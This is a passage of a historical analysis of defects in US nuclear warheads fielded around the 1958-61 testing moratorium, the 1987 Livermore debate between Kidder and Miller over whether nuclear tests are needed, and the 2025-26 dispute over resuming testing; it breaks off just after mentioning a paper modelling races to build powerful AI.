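The United States had 18 nuclear weapon designs in its stockpile in 1958. It retired one and added seven during the moratorium, leaving 24 in 1961. Four of the 24 had problems that only further nuclear tests could resolve. Ten more designs entered the stockpile by 1964, and five of them had such problems too. Miller and colleagues don't name the weapons behind these totals, but sorting their list of affected weapons by entry date gives the same numbers.

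| Designs | Number | Designs that needed nuclear tests after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| From the 1958 stockpile, still in service in 1961 | 17 | 1 (B28/W49) |
| Added during the moratorium | 7 | 3 (W47, B43, W44) |
| Added from then until 1964 | 10 | 5 (W45, W52, W59, W50, B57) |

Eight of the 17 newer designs had problems that needed tests, against one of the 17 older ones. The older designs were mostly simpler, and the services retired them before they got very old, so their better record does not show that their designers were more careful. The designs that arrived after testing resumed did no better than those that arrived during the moratorium. This is not very surprising, because a new warhead took several years to develop and much of the work on the later ones was done while tests were impossible.

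The totals leave out the W40 and the W38. The W38 was never tested, so it may have worked perfectly or been as weak as the W52.

*Stockpile surveillance*, a review by Johnson, Keller and colleagues written after American nuclear testing had ended, reports that every weapon type expected in the stockpile in 2000 had had some problem. The laboratories found these problems through inspections, routine handling and research as well as nuclear tests. Many involved non-nuclear parts, which engineers can test as often as they like. The early 1960s stand out because so many of the faults affected the nuclear explosion itself.

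### Did nuclear tests find the faults?

Miller and colleagues write that in three-quarters of the affected designs, the laboratories identified the problems only because they were still testing. Fetter writes that a nuclear test revealed a problem in a stockpiled weapon only once, and that in every other case the test assessed a problem people already considered possible.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as finding a fault. Miller and colleagues support their claim with a list that groups together problems that tests "identified or evaluated". That category includes cases like the Polaris warhead's corroded fissile material, which inspection had already revealed, so their three-quarters figure is probably too high.

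Fetter's figure of one is also hard to accept. The designers knew that the W45 and B43 contained an ageing component, so he could class those tests as checks on a recognized possibility. But the designers expected the weapons to work, and did not know until the tests how far the yield would fall short. The W52 is a clearer case, because its designers were confident in it and the test proved them wrong. A nuclear test also showed that the Polaris warhead was vulnerable to a defender's explosion. Tests revealed, in the ordinary sense of the word, at least four problems in deployed weapons of this period.

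Fetter's claims about timing are better supported. He counts two-thirds of all the stockpile problems as design errors, most of them in warheads from the late 1950s, and finds that the laboratories detected and resolved all of these errors within four years of first production. But four years was almost the whole service life of an average weapon retired before 1958.

Kidder reached a similar view in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, a 1987 Livermore study. It reviews the problems of 14 designs and concludes that those problems had little or no relevance to keeping the weapons of 1987 reliable. This conclusion does not change the record of the early 1960s.

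### The defects sorted

The table below lists the main defects in designs that entered the stockpile from 1958 to 1963. Several weapons appear more than once because they had more than one fault.

| Group | Warhead and year of entry | Problem | Known at deployment? | How it came to light | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and worked around | W47 (1960) | Primary not one-point safe | Yes | Safety tests in October 1958 | Safing device, then a new primary |
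| Unknown at the time | W47 (1960) | Vulnerable to a defender's nuclear explosion | No | Nuclear test | Changed design, with a further test |
| Unknown at the time | B28 (1958) | Doubtful one-point safety | No | New analysis in 1959 | Safer version, already tested |
| Unknown at the time | W40 (1959) | Doubtful one-point safety | Unclear | Unclear | Temporary fix in 1959, permanent fix in 1963 |
| Unknown at the time | B43, W44 (1961); W59 (1962); W50, B57 (1963) | Not one-point safe in some conditions | Unclear | Los Alamos's findings on the B43 in 1961; unclear for the others | Safer versions, after nuclear tests |
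| Changed without a test | W52 (1962) | Fraction of expected yield | No | Nuclear test | Redesign and successful test within three months |
| Aged | W45 (1962) | Half of expected yield | No | Nuclear test in aged condition | Five tests and new maintenance |
| Aged | W45 (1962) | Deformed explosive | No | Unclear | Modified explosive, with a nuclear test |
| Aged | B43 (1961) | Half of expected yield | No | Nuclear test of an aged bomb | New maintenance, after further tests |
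| Aged | B28/W49, W44, W59, W50, B57 | Same sensitivity to ageing | Unclear for the later designs | Results from similar weapons | Maintenance checked or revised |
| Aged | W47 (1960) | Corroded safing device | No | Inspection of samples | New primary, with a nuclear test |
| Aged | W47 (1960) | Corroded fissile material | No | Inspection | Limit set by a nuclear test; worst warheads removed |

The five Los Alamos designs with one-point safety problems are the hardest to classify. Miller and colleagues state that experts thought each affected weapon was adequately tested and reliable when it entered the stockpile, which would mean the faults were unknown at the time. But the W59, W50 and B57 entered in 1962 and 1963, after Los Alamos had recognized the B43's problem, so the laboratory must at least have wondered about similar primaries. If it delivered any of the three with a known safety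 problem, that weapon belongs with the original Polaris warhead among the weapons fielded with known problems.

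## Was the test ban at fault, or the decision to deploy without tests?

For more than twenty years the public knew little about these defects. In 1983 Jack Rosengren, a physicist at the defence contractor R&D Associates, described several of them in an unclassified study of the difficulties with a nuclear freeze, a popular proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Rosengren argued from past experience that a ban on underground tests would severely undercut the United States' ability to keep its stockpile reliable. The moratorium was the closest the United States had come to a test ban, so the defects from those years became evidence about whether to stop testing again.

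### Kidder's answer

Ray Kidder, a senior weapons physicist at Livermore with access to secret records, answered Rosengren in two papers. In *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren report*, he narrowed the question from whether any weapon had ever needed a nuclear test after deployment to whether the government needed more tests to remain confident in a stockpile of thoroughly tested weapons. Early in 1987, in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, he concluded that none of Rosengren's examples showed that more tests were needed to maintain confidence in such a stockpile.

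Of the six warheads Kidder discussed, he argued that three had not needed nuclear tests to find or correct their problems: the W56, W58 and W68, which armed the Minuteman, Polaris A3 and Poseidon missiles. The other three, the W45, W47 and W52, had entered service without adequate testing, and he argued that their failures showed only the consequences of deploying weapons that way. He said the government should identify and fix any such weapons still in the 1980s stockpile.

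His argument depends on the difference between maintaining already tested warheads without further tests and designing new ones without tests. The United States kept designing after it stopped testing in 1958. Los Alamos changed the explosive in the W52, Livermore relied on a new safing device in the W47, and the services accepted seven new designs in under three years. What happened to those weapons is therefore weak evidence about how tested warheads would fare if left unchanged.

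### Two reports from one laboratory

On 30 March 1987 five congressmen, including Les Aspin, and Senator Edward Kennedy wrote to Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore. They asked him to let Kidder study whether past warhead problems proved that the country needed nuclear tests to find or correct faults, or whether inspection, non-nuclear tests and remanufacture (building new copies of old warheads) would be enough. Batzel agreed, promised Kidder the materials he needed, and said that George Miller, who ran the laboratory's weapons work, would prepare a separate report. In October 1987 Livermore issued the two studies, which reached opposing conclusions although the people who wrote them had access to the same kind of secret data.

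Miller and colleagues answered "yes" to the congressmen's first question. They answered the second with a qualified "yes" for the short term and a definite "no" for the longer term. By the short term they meant the time it takes weapon scientists to lose their judgement without nuclear tests, which they estimated from the moratorium could be as little as three to five years.

They also attacked Kidder's key phrase, writing that there is "no such thing as a 'thoroughly tested' weapon." No budget would cover nuclear tests of a warhead at every temperature, at every age and after every kind of rough handling, and safety rules change after a weapon enters service. Experts had believed each faulty weapon was adequately tested when it was delivered. If so, Kidder could call a weapon "inadequately tested" only after it had failed.

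This objection is strong against one of Kidder's three examples but weak against the other two. In 1962 the W52's designers knew that no nuclear test had included its new explosive, and in 1960 Livermore knew that it had not been able to run the tests it wanted for an inherently safe W47. Both gaps were apparent at the time. But the W45's designers believed they had tested it well, and nobody had expected age to halve its yield, so it was inadequately tested only by a standard adopted after it failed.

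Testing standards had changed by 1987, which supports Kidder's argument. Miller and colleagues describe a test of a warhead that had been taken from service and slightly altered to imitate ageing. They call it typical of the tests the laboratories then ran on every new system. A test like that might well have caught the W45's fault before many warheads were old enough for it to matter.

### Could a factory make the same warhead twice?

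Kidder's advice to keep tested designs assumes that factories can reproduce them, and he looked for evidence of this in the record of nuclear tests. *No Serious Problems* (Mello 1995), a review for the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs, reports that Kidder sorted American tests into four groups and found "remarkably" good agreement between predicted and measured yields. He reasoned that this would have been impossible if warheads were sensitive to the small variations that occur in any factory. Los Alamos had also deliberately made a plutonium component outside its specifications, and the device worked in a Nevada test.

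Miller and colleagues agreed that first predictions were usually right, but gave another reason. Designers put extra margin, or "fat", into a new device before its first test, and experienced senior colleagues checked the prediction. Surprises came later, when designers trimmed that margin to turn the device into a practical weapon.

Their best example was the W84, the warhead for the ground-launched cruise missile. Livermore made several small changes between the last development version and the production version, and judged each harmless. It then tested a warhead that had been in service for a year, and the yield was lower than expected. None of the known changes, separately or together, could explain the loss. Only three years had passed since the test that certified the final development version's yield. The designers concluded that something they had never thought to specify had changed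 in the factory, and they wondered what might change over decades.

Mello also attributes problems with weapons like the W84 to inadequate testing, because nobody had tested the production version before deployment. That may be correct, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a critic can blame any surprise on a missing test after the fact. Kidder could offer a more practical reply. Once the laboratory had tested the production W84, little uncertainty about it remained, and a halt to testing would not bring that uncertainty back unless someone changed the warhead.

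Some supporters of tighter limits outside the laboratories were willing to allow some testing. In *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* (1987), Feiveson and von Hippel of Princeton University, with Paine, argued against Miller, Brown and their colleague Nordyke, who opposed any reduction in the existing 150-kiloton limit. The three proposed unlimited tests below one kiloton at a special site, and an average of one larger test a year, of up to 15 kilotons, to check the reliability of the stockpile. Kidder went further than they did, because he thought the government could do without any such tests.

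### What the one-third statistic counts

The main number in the 1987 debate comes from Miller and colleagues, who wrote that one-third of all the designs placed in the stockpile since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. They counted 41 designs, 16 from Livermore and 25 from Los Alamos. Their list of affected weapons has 15 entries, six from Livermore and nine from Los Alamos, which is 37 percent of the total, slightly more than one-third.

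The figure counts designs, however serious or trivial the problem was. The W52, whose yield was too low to be of military use, has the same weight as the B28, whose test in aged condition confirmed that the existing maintenance was sound. Some of the entries are not failures in the ordinary sense:

- Livermore could not manufacture one complex part of the W79, an artillery shell, in time. The Army knowingly accepted a simpler version, and a later nuclear test certified an improvement.
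- Los Alamos corrected the W80's low-temperature fault before the warhead was deployed.
- New safety requirements stopped production of a new version of the B61 bomb before any had been deployed. The laboratory then had to test a safer primary.
- A test removed a safety concern about the Livermore weapon that remains secret, so the weapon may never have had a fault.

Excluding the W80 and the B61, because the services never received the versions in question, leaves 13 of 41 designs, or 32 percent. The choice of what to include therefore changes the fraction little, but it matters more to what the fraction means, because readers told that a third of designs needed further tests will probably assume that a third might not have worked.

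### Taking out the moratorium's weapons

Kidder made a similar count in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* and found that nine of the 14 commonly cited cases, which he called the "Sixties Nine", came from the 1960s. Mello quotes Kidder's explanation that the hurry during the moratorium had produced "a stockpile that was very poorly tested by today's standards". The nine are evidently the W47, W45, W52, B28, B43, W44, W50, B57 and W59, since those are the only early weapons on Livermore's official list. That list has one more entry than Kidder's, probably the secret weapon.

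A defect rate that excludes the weapons of the 1960s has to leave out the sound designs of those years as well as the nine defective ones. Subtracting only the nine from the 15 defective designs leaves six out of 41, or 15 percent, which understates the rate because the 41 still include the sound designs of the 1960s. In the table below, the counts by date of entry come from Miller and colleagues, and the percentages follow from them.

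| Designs counted | Number | Needed nuclear tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since 1958 | 41 | 15 | 37% |
| Without the 7 that arrived during the moratorium | 34 | 12 | 35% |
| Without those 7 and the 10 that arrived by 1964 | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Without those 17 and the B28 | 23 | 6 | 26% |

Even after the largest cut, about a quarter of the designs remain on the list. The true share for later weapons may be higher, because the last row probably still includes sound designs that arrived in 1958, before testing stopped. Miller and colleagues' snapshots of the stockpile show four new designs arriving between 1964 and 1970, and 11 more by 1987. At least five of those 15, or a third, needed tests.

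So the moratorium did not create the one-third statistic, and Kidder could not explain it away by excluding the moratorium's weapons. His stronger point is that the early group had worse defects. One warhead had a fraction of its promised yield, two lost half their yield with age, and a large fraction of another type would have been duds. As far as the published list shows, nothing that bad reached the services later. The W84's shortfall made its designers worry that it was operating close to its limits, and Livermore accepted the rebuilt W68's lower yield.

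Blaming the rush during the moratorium for all nine, as Mello does, is also too simple. The B28 was ready before testing stopped, but it still had the ageing problem and doubts about its safety, because designers in 1956 and 1957 did not yet understand either danger. A weapon could be poorly tested by later standards even if its designers had been free to test as much as they liked.

### Three quarters of the problems

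The companion claim, that testing identified the problems in three quarters of the affected designs, is weaker because it includes faults that tests only evaluated. The breakdown by laboratory also casts doubt on it.

Miller and colleagues credit nuclear tests with discovering problems in three of Livermore's six designs, the W84, W47 and W45. The total would reach three quarters of the list only if at least eight of the nine Los Alamos designs also qualified. Tests directly exposed faults in four of those nine, the W80, B61, W52 and B43. The other five, the B28, W44, W50, B57 and W59, are on the list partly because they shared the sensitivity to ageing that tests of similar weapons had revealed.

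Tests directly exposed the fault in seven of the 15 weapons. Counting every weapon to which a discovery applied raises the figure to 12, or 80 percent. Both counts are defensible. The higher one fairly measures how many designs benefited from testing, but it makes one discovery look like several. Seven of the nine early weapons had the same ageing problem, so a few tests of old warheads would have determined whether it was found in all seven or in none.

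The number of designs is also small compared with the number of faults. Mello describes a 1994 Sandia study of thirty years of stockpile history. Of some 300 problems, half had no effect on reliability and at least another 40 percent had only a slight effect. Fewer than one in ten would have reduced the chance of reaching the certified yield by ten percentage points or more. Mello wrote for an organisation that opposed the laboratories' spending plans, and he relied on Dan Kerlinsky, an adviser to the Secretary of Energy who had seen classified material. The thirty years would have begun in about 1964, so the study may have missed much of the worst period.

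### What both sides accepted

The two Livermore reports agreed on much. Kidder and Miller both thought the 1987 stockpile was highly reliable. Neither denied that the W45, W47 and W52 had been seriously defective, or that Livermore and Los Alamos had used nuclear tests to fix them. They also agreed about some of Rosengren's other examples. Miller and colleagues write that designers dealt with corrosion in the W58 without a new test, using calculations and a test of another weapon, and they leave the W56 off their list. The W68 was the only one of the six warheads for which the two sides disagreed about whether a test had been necessary.

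Miller and colleagues also acknowledged that most stockpile problems had been solved without a nuclear test to certify the repair. They credited the experience of people who had taken part in tests, while Kidder thought a good, tested design and an orderly production system mattered more. He expected the government would eventually be able to trust remanufactured weapons even if the engineers responsible had never seen a test.

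Nobody in the dispute defended what Los Alamos had done with the W52. Miller and colleagues ruled out a change of explosive without a nuclear test, and Kidder wanted factories to use the original materials. In 1993 Carson Mark, the Los Alamos physicist who had doubted Teller's forecast at Woods Hole, called the reliability argument against a halt in testing "utter rubbish", as long as nobody made any change or improvement that could affect how a certified weapon's nuclear system behaved.

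Both reports also called for preparation. Kidder recommended a programme to ensure the country could maintain its stockpile without tests. Miller and colleagues wanted better computers, new equipment for non-nuclear experiments and a large facility for fusion research. They warned that these measures could slow but not stop the loss of expertise, and that computer calculations "have yet to (and may never)" replace nuclear tests.

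### Miller changes his mind

In March 1992 Miller told a House panel that the country was not ready for tighter limits, using the same sentence as the 1987 report. The United States carried out its last nuclear test that September. The government then set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program, under which the laboratories study and maintain warheads with inspections, computer simulations and experiments that give no nuclear yield. The program included much of what Miller and colleagues had asked for.

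Their old report remained useful to opponents of a permanent ban. *Senate Hearing 105-267*, on the test ban treaty that President Clinton signed in 1996, includes the whole document as an exhibit. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

Mark Schneider, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy and a former Pentagon and State Department official, revived the argument in September 2025 in *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing*. He drew on some of the cases from the 1987 report and warned that more than 30 years without tests had put the reliability of American weapons at risk. He wrote that relying on stewardship was in most instances like putting a new aircraft into service without flying it first. He also thought that the laboratories had acquired "vested interests" in the present arrangement.

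Miller, a retired director of Livermore who had helped create the programme Schneider was attacking, replied two months later. As a young designer he had been responsible for more than a dozen nuclear tests, and he had managed the development of the W84. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025), he concluded that the United States did not currently need nuclear tests to keep high confidence in its warheads.

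Miller did not withdraw the facts presented in 1987, and he still found the old cases valuable. But he wrote that "much" of the data concerned problems from the early development of the modern stockpile and was "extremely unlikely to appear in today's considerations". Designers now use the old cases to check simulations, and they can explain many results that once puzzled them.

Better tools account for part of the change. Miller reports that computers have become ten million times more powerful in thirty years, and that designers have replaced many adjustable numbers in their calculations with measured physics. In 1987 designers had to tune a calculation to fit each test, sometimes differently for closely related designs. Now one set of calculations can often match a broad category of warheads, although no single approach yet matches every past test. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility,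 lasers heat and compress materials to the conditions of a nuclear explosion, and they first ignited fusion fuel in December 2022.

The procedure for judging weapons has changed too. Every year, teams from the rival laboratory and groups appointed to find mistakes examine the evidence. The directors of the three laboratories and the commander of the country's strategic forces then separately advise the President on whether a nuclear test is needed. In 1959, the confidence of the W52's own designers seems to have been enough.

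Miller wrote in 2025 that stewardship is valid as long as any modifications are "well grounded in the past nuclear test data base" and leave enough margin. This is close to the distinction Kidder drew in 1986 between tested designs and new ones. Since testing ended in 1992, the laboratories' main question has changed from whether an untried idea would work to whether a warhead that once worked still does.

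Miller's premise, by contrast, has hardly changed. In 1987 he wrote that nobody could test a warhead thoroughly, so the government depended on experts, and only continued testing could keep their judgement sharp. In 2025 he wrote that there had never been enough tests to certify a weapon, and that certification had always been a statement of expert judgement. But he now thinks experts can sharpen their judgement in ways other than testing.

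Readers without a security clearance cannot check the most important evidence for this because, according to Miller, most of the programme's successes remain classified. He recommends a thorough outside review with access to all the data. The last one took place in 1999. Schneider's charge of vested interests is partly fair, since the laboratories' budgets now depend on stewardship. But in 1987 they depended on testing, and Miller defended testing then. He had long experience and institutional loyalties when he took each position, so neither is a good reason to prefer his earlier position or his later one.

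The two men also disagree about money. Schneider claimed that one year's running costs for the laser facility would pay for enough testing to assure the stockpile. Miller puts those costs at about $400 million, while the 1985 testing programme cost $1.65 billion in today's prices. He adds that a return to testing would probably cost more, because there are now more regulations, and would consume much of the laboratories' research budget.

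Miller considers overconfidence the main risk for the laboratories, and it was also the main weakness in the case of the W52. He does not think a few demonstration tests would cure it, because they would probably succeed and might make people even more sure of themselves. He thinks only a large programme that attempted difficult designs and allowed them to fail would teach humility, and he considers such a programme unnecessary.

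His argument is most open to challenge when applied to the warheads the programme is now moving towards. The laboratories are beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from anything they have tested, although Miller says that these are still well understood. Carson Mark would have ruled out any such change that could affect the nuclear system. The W52 also looked like a moderate change to a familiar kind of warhead. The new designs have wider margins and far better calculations, but the case for them relies on the judgement that a change is small enough, and that judgement was wrong in 1959.

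### What the United States has decided

On 30 October 2025, shortly before Miller's reply, President Trump announced on social media that he had instructed the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Goodman and Mallin note in *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?* that the Heritage Foundation's Project 2025, a set of policy proposals for his administration, had recommended a return to testing. But Trump justified the instruction by what other countries were doing and did not mention any defect in American warheads.

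Three days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said of the planned tests that "these are not nuclear explosions", according to the Hoover Institution, which noted that the size of any tests was still unclear. Even Payne (2026), a co-founder of Schneider's institute, was cautious about what the order meant, writing in *U.S. Nuclear Weapon Testing?* in January only that the President "appears to have directed" the country to begin the kind of testing that others were doing.

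In February 2026 a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The international network that monitors for nuclear explosions had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, in the region of China's test site. Another official said that the United States could not determine the yield from the seismic signal because China might have muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) bases its main argument for testing on this accusation and similar ones against Russia. Schneider also thinks that even small tests help to assess reliability, but the article does not discuss the warheads of 1958 to 1961.

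The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* explains that American law forbids underground nuclear tests after 30 September 1996 unless another country carries one out. A President who accepts the accusation that China tested in 2020 could argue that the prohibition has lapsed. The Federation wants Congress to require a technical reason for any return to testing, which would bring the dispute back to the questions Kidder and Miller argued about.

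The United States could not resume nuclear testing quickly. The Biden administration aimed to be able to conduct an underground test within 36 months of a decision, according to *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, an analysis by CISAC, a Stanford University research centre. In 1961, the United States responded to the Soviet Union's return to testing with a test of its own within the same month.

As of early December 2026, the United States is not known to have set off a nuclear explosion since 1992. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons programme, detonated a chemical explosive underground in Nevada. The NNSA (2026) said the experiment was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links it to the muffled tests that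 American officials suspect China of conducting. A week after the explosion, the US administration was seeking an agreement with China that would let each country visit the other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

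## Did competition override the checking of these weapons?

Kidder blamed the worst defects on the decision to deploy warheads without adequate tests, but this does not explain why officials made that decision. *Nuclear strategy and the development of military technology* (2010), a study of the Navy's submarine missiles, discusses strategy, bureaucracy and technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by a logic of its own. Four more specific factors could explain the decisions about the warheads of 1958 to 1961: the race with the Soviet Union, rivalry inside the United States, a moratorium that stopped nuclear tests while deployment continued, and the designers' overconfidence. These explanations predict different things, and none fits every case.

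### The race with the Soviet Union

If fear of falling behind drove decisions, officials should have kept to delivery dates even when checks threatened to cause delays, especially when tension was high. Polaris fits this pattern. Sputnik had led to the October 1960 date, and officials kept it even after Livermore found the primary unsafe and could no longer test a better one. The Navy also accepted a shorter range to stay on schedule. According to Graham Spinardi's *From Polaris to Trident* (1994), the first missile went to sea with a range of 1,200 nautical miles, although the Navy wanted 1,500 and had to wait for the next version to get it.

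The race also affected warhead design, because the services put low weight ahead of endurance. Miller and colleagues report that a University of California advisory committee examined this in the 1980s and agreed that the laboratories could design sturdier warheads if the Pentagon gave endurance a high priority. The committee added that these warheads would be either larger and heavier or lower in yield. The Pentagon did not list endurance as a goal until 1982, and even then did not rank it against the other requirements.

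The B28 bomb does not fit well with the idea that competition overrode checking. Osborne and Sayer wrote their warning in June 1959, during the dispute over West Berlin that Khrushchev had started the previous November by demanding that Western troops leave. The services in effect grounded the bomb, whereas a military that always put readiness first would have kept flying it. Los Alamos also held back a weapon close to production after hydronuclear experiments gave discouraging results, until it could test a safe design.

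The difference may be partly because the Air Force had alternatives. The stockpile held more than 12,000 warheads at the end of 1959, so bombers could carry other weapons while the B28 was restricted. The Polaris missile had only the W47.

Officials' response also depended on the kind of fault. In the published cases from these years, they acted when they learned that an accident might cause a nuclear explosion. They fitted the W47 with a safing device, restricted the B28, withdrew the W40 for a month and waited for a safe version of the weapon near production. They were much more willing to assume that a weapon would work, as with the W52's new explosive and the W38, which nobody ever tested. An accident would have happened in full view at an American or allied base, but nobody would have discovered a dud until a war. The five Los Alamos designs that later needed safety tests may be exceptions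 to the pattern on safety, since it is unclear how much the laboratory knew when it delivered them.

Safety problems did not always get as quick a response as they had in 1959. In 1974 Robert Peurifoy, Sandia's director of weapon development, pressed for safety improvements to older weapons that might detonate in a fire or a crash. Some of his colleagues objected that a retrofit would imply Sandia had made mistakes, and that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway. The services kept the last of the older weapons that fell short of the 1968 standards on quick-reaction alert until 1990. The country was testing throughout those years, so a moratorium did not cause the delay.

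The political scientist Scott Sagan examined this kind of behaviour in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near-accidents in American nuclear forces. He compared two theories. According to the first, organisations can run dangerous technology safely if their leaders put safety first, add backup devices and learn from mistakes. According to the second, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, safety always competes with other goals, and extra devices can cause failures of their own. Sagan found more support for Perrow's theory than he had expected. The grounding of the B28 supports the first theory, but the W47's safing device, which protected the crew and disabled the weapon, closely fits Perrow's.

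### Rivalry inside the United States

If rivalry between the laboratories caused the defects, Livermore should have made bolder promises than Los Alamos and delivered worse weapons. Teller did make the bolder promise at Woods Hole. But 36 percent of Los Alamos designs and 38 percent of Livermore designs needed further nuclear tests after deployment, and seven of the nine early cases came from Los Alamos. These counts don't reflect how serious each fault was, but each laboratory had at least one disaster, Livermore with the W47 and Los Alamos with the W52.

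Rivalry can also improve checking, because a competitor has a motive to look for faults. Bradbury's doubts about the Polaris warhead reached a senator and then the AEC's chairman in 1959, though he softened them when the chairman asked about them. Nobody seems to have organised such criticism. Miller and colleagues mention no Livermore review of the change of explosive in the W52.

Competition between the services helped make the Polaris warhead ambitious, but the Secretary of Defense set the schedule in response to the arms race. The Navy had its own reason to deliver on time, since a late Polaris would probably have helped the Air Force in the next budget, but the date was already fixed.

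### A pause in testing without a pause in deployment

Weapons whose development straddled the test halt had problems more often than those the laboratories had finished before it, as one would expect if the trouble came from stopping tests while production continued. Three of the seven designs fielded during the moratorium had problems that needed nuclear tests, as did five of the ten fielded in the next three years, compared with one of the 17 older designs. The W47 is the clearest case, because Livermore knew which tests it wanted but could not run them for almost three years.

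The moratorium did not create most of the faults. The B28's safety problem already existed in 1958, and the designers found it when the moratorium gave them time to review old results. The W45 and the B43 lost yield with age, which testing a new warhead would not have revealed. The moratorium better explains why known faults lasted so long, though not why the W52 went to the Army untested after testing had resumed.

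### Confident designers

Overconfident designers would skip tests they could have run, and would be wrong about things they had not thought to doubt. The W52 fits both predictions. The W45 fits the second, since its designers had no reason to think that ageing would matter. The W47's designers were also sure of their warhead, but its safing device later corroded.

Overconfidence is easy to diagnose afterwards, though. Of the 24 designs in the 1961 stockpile, 20 had no problem that required another nuclear test, and the people responsible for them may have been just as confident as those responsible for the other four. Not all the designers were complacent, either. Osborne and Sayer cast doubt on weapons that their own laboratory had certified, and their superiors listened.

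Interviews by Donald MacKenzie and Spinardi support Fetter's idea that a halt in testing can make designers surer of themselves. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the two sociologists interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. They concluded that design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Designers learn how far to trust their calculations by comparing their predictions with test results. Some interviewees worried that designers who worked without tests would come to trust their computer programs too much.

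It is also hard to tell how much of the engineers' confidence came from pressure, since a delivery date gives an engineer a motive to judge the evidence good enough. Miller and colleagues feared similar pressure if a test ban forced the country to rebuild old weapons. If the responsible engineers refused to certify a rebuilt warhead, they wrote, "pressures could produce individuals who would". They compared this with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after managers overrode engineers' warnings about the cold. They did not say whether anyone had put such pressure on the W52's designers.

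Competition overrode checking in some cases but not others. The arms race kept the Polaris deployment date fixed, and a second laboratory's ambition made the warhead harder to get right. Neither explains the W52, whose designers could have had a test but did not think they needed one.

### Three ways it might have gone differently

The table shows how three changes would probably have affected the main faults.

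| Fault | Testing continues | Polaris has no fixed date | No untested design enters service |
|---|---|---|---|
| W47: safing device jams | Probably avoided | Perhaps noticed earlier | Avoided |
| W52: low yield | Probably avoided | No change | Avoided only if the rule outlasted the moratorium |
| B28: doubtful one-point safety | Perhaps noticed later | No change | No change |
| W45 and B43: yield falls with age | Little change | No change | Little change |

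Without a moratorium, Livermore could have tested its redesigned primary in the Nevada series the AEC expected to hold in spring 1959, and again in the Pacific in 1960. After the Nevada series, it would have had about 18 months to get a safe primary into production. That might not have been long enough, since Los Alamos later needed a long series of tests to produce a safe version of the B43. The W52 is a simpler case, because a routine test of the new explosive would have exposed the failure before the Army had the warhead.

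Continued testing would have helped much less with the B28. Designers busy preparing the next series might have taken longer to re-examine the last one. The Soviet Union would also have kept testing, causing more fallout and perhaps speeding up progress on Soviet warheads. Eisenhower stopped testing to avoid this.

Without a fixed date for Polaris, the Navy could have waited, but the primary would still have been unsafe because the moratorium prevented Livermore from testing a replacement. American diplomats were negotiating a permanent test ban in 1959, so waiting for tests might have meant waiting forever. Engineers could have used the time to monitor early safing devices, but it is unknown whether corrosion would have appeared within a year or two.

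In hindsight, a delay seems to have carried little risk. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles to between 10 and 25, which ended the belief in a missile gap. Officials did not have that estimate when they could have delayed deployment. The early patrols may also have deterred the Soviet Union despite defective warheads, as long as its leaders believed the missiles would work.

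A moratorium that also kept untested designs out of the stockpile comes closest to Kidder's advice. It would have stopped the W47 until tests resumed, just as discouraging results stopped the Los Alamos weapon that was near production. It would not have caught the B28 or the ageing fault, because the designers thought they had tested those weapons properly. It would have stopped the W52 only if the rule had outlasted the moratorium, because the Army received that warhead seven months after testing resumed.

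Eisenhower would have found such a rule hard to introduce. He had promised the laboratories that weapons work would continue as urgently as before, and his opponents already thought he was giving up too much. The Pentagon would have fought the rule unless the Soviet Union accepted it too. Seismographs can detect a large underground explosion, but they cannot show whether a factory has begun to make a new warhead, so inspectors would have needed access that neither country was ready to give.

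### How far the evidence reaches

All these cases are American. The Soviet Union stopped testing for almost as long and must also have faced choices about untested designs. If historians had comparable records of Soviet defects, they could begin to separate the effects of a pause from the habits of American laboratories.

Even the American numbers are small, so reclassifying one or two weapons would considerably change the comparison between three faulty designs out of seven and one out of 17. Accidents have tested the safety judgements only weakly. Thorn and Westervelt count the crash at Palomares as a success for the retrofitted B28, but a crash without a nuclear yield cannot show whether the original design was slightly or badly unsafe.

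Much of the relevant material is still secret, including most of the calculations behind the retrofit and the identity of several weapons. The public evidence comes largely from the laboratories. Miller and colleagues at Livermore and Thorn and Westervelt at Los Alamos both published in 1987, when Congress was considering tighter limits on testing, and both concluded that stopping tests is dangerous. Writers making that case would naturally describe faults that tests had uncovered or repaired, and say less about the larger number that engineers handled in other ways. Kidder disagreed with their conclusion, but he too worked at Livermore and used its files.

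The laboratories had a stake in the debate over testing, but their accounts still have value. Los Alamos had nothing to gain from the story of the W52, which shows that its own designers were wrong, so the admission is more believable than a claim of success would be. The bias is a bigger problem in what the accounts leave out. The 1987 debate was over whether tests were necessary, and the people writing for it had little reason to record who had insisted on a delivery date, or who had asked for more time and been refused. Such evidence would bear directly on the race and rivalry explanations, but it is the thinnest part of the published record. Sagan found that organisations with nuclear weapons had often played down their own near-accidents, so an absence of complaints in the files would be weak evidence that nobody complained.

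### A model of a race

The race explanation also has a mathematical version. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful artificial intelligence. They thought the model could also apply to other technological races in which arriving first brings a large advantage.

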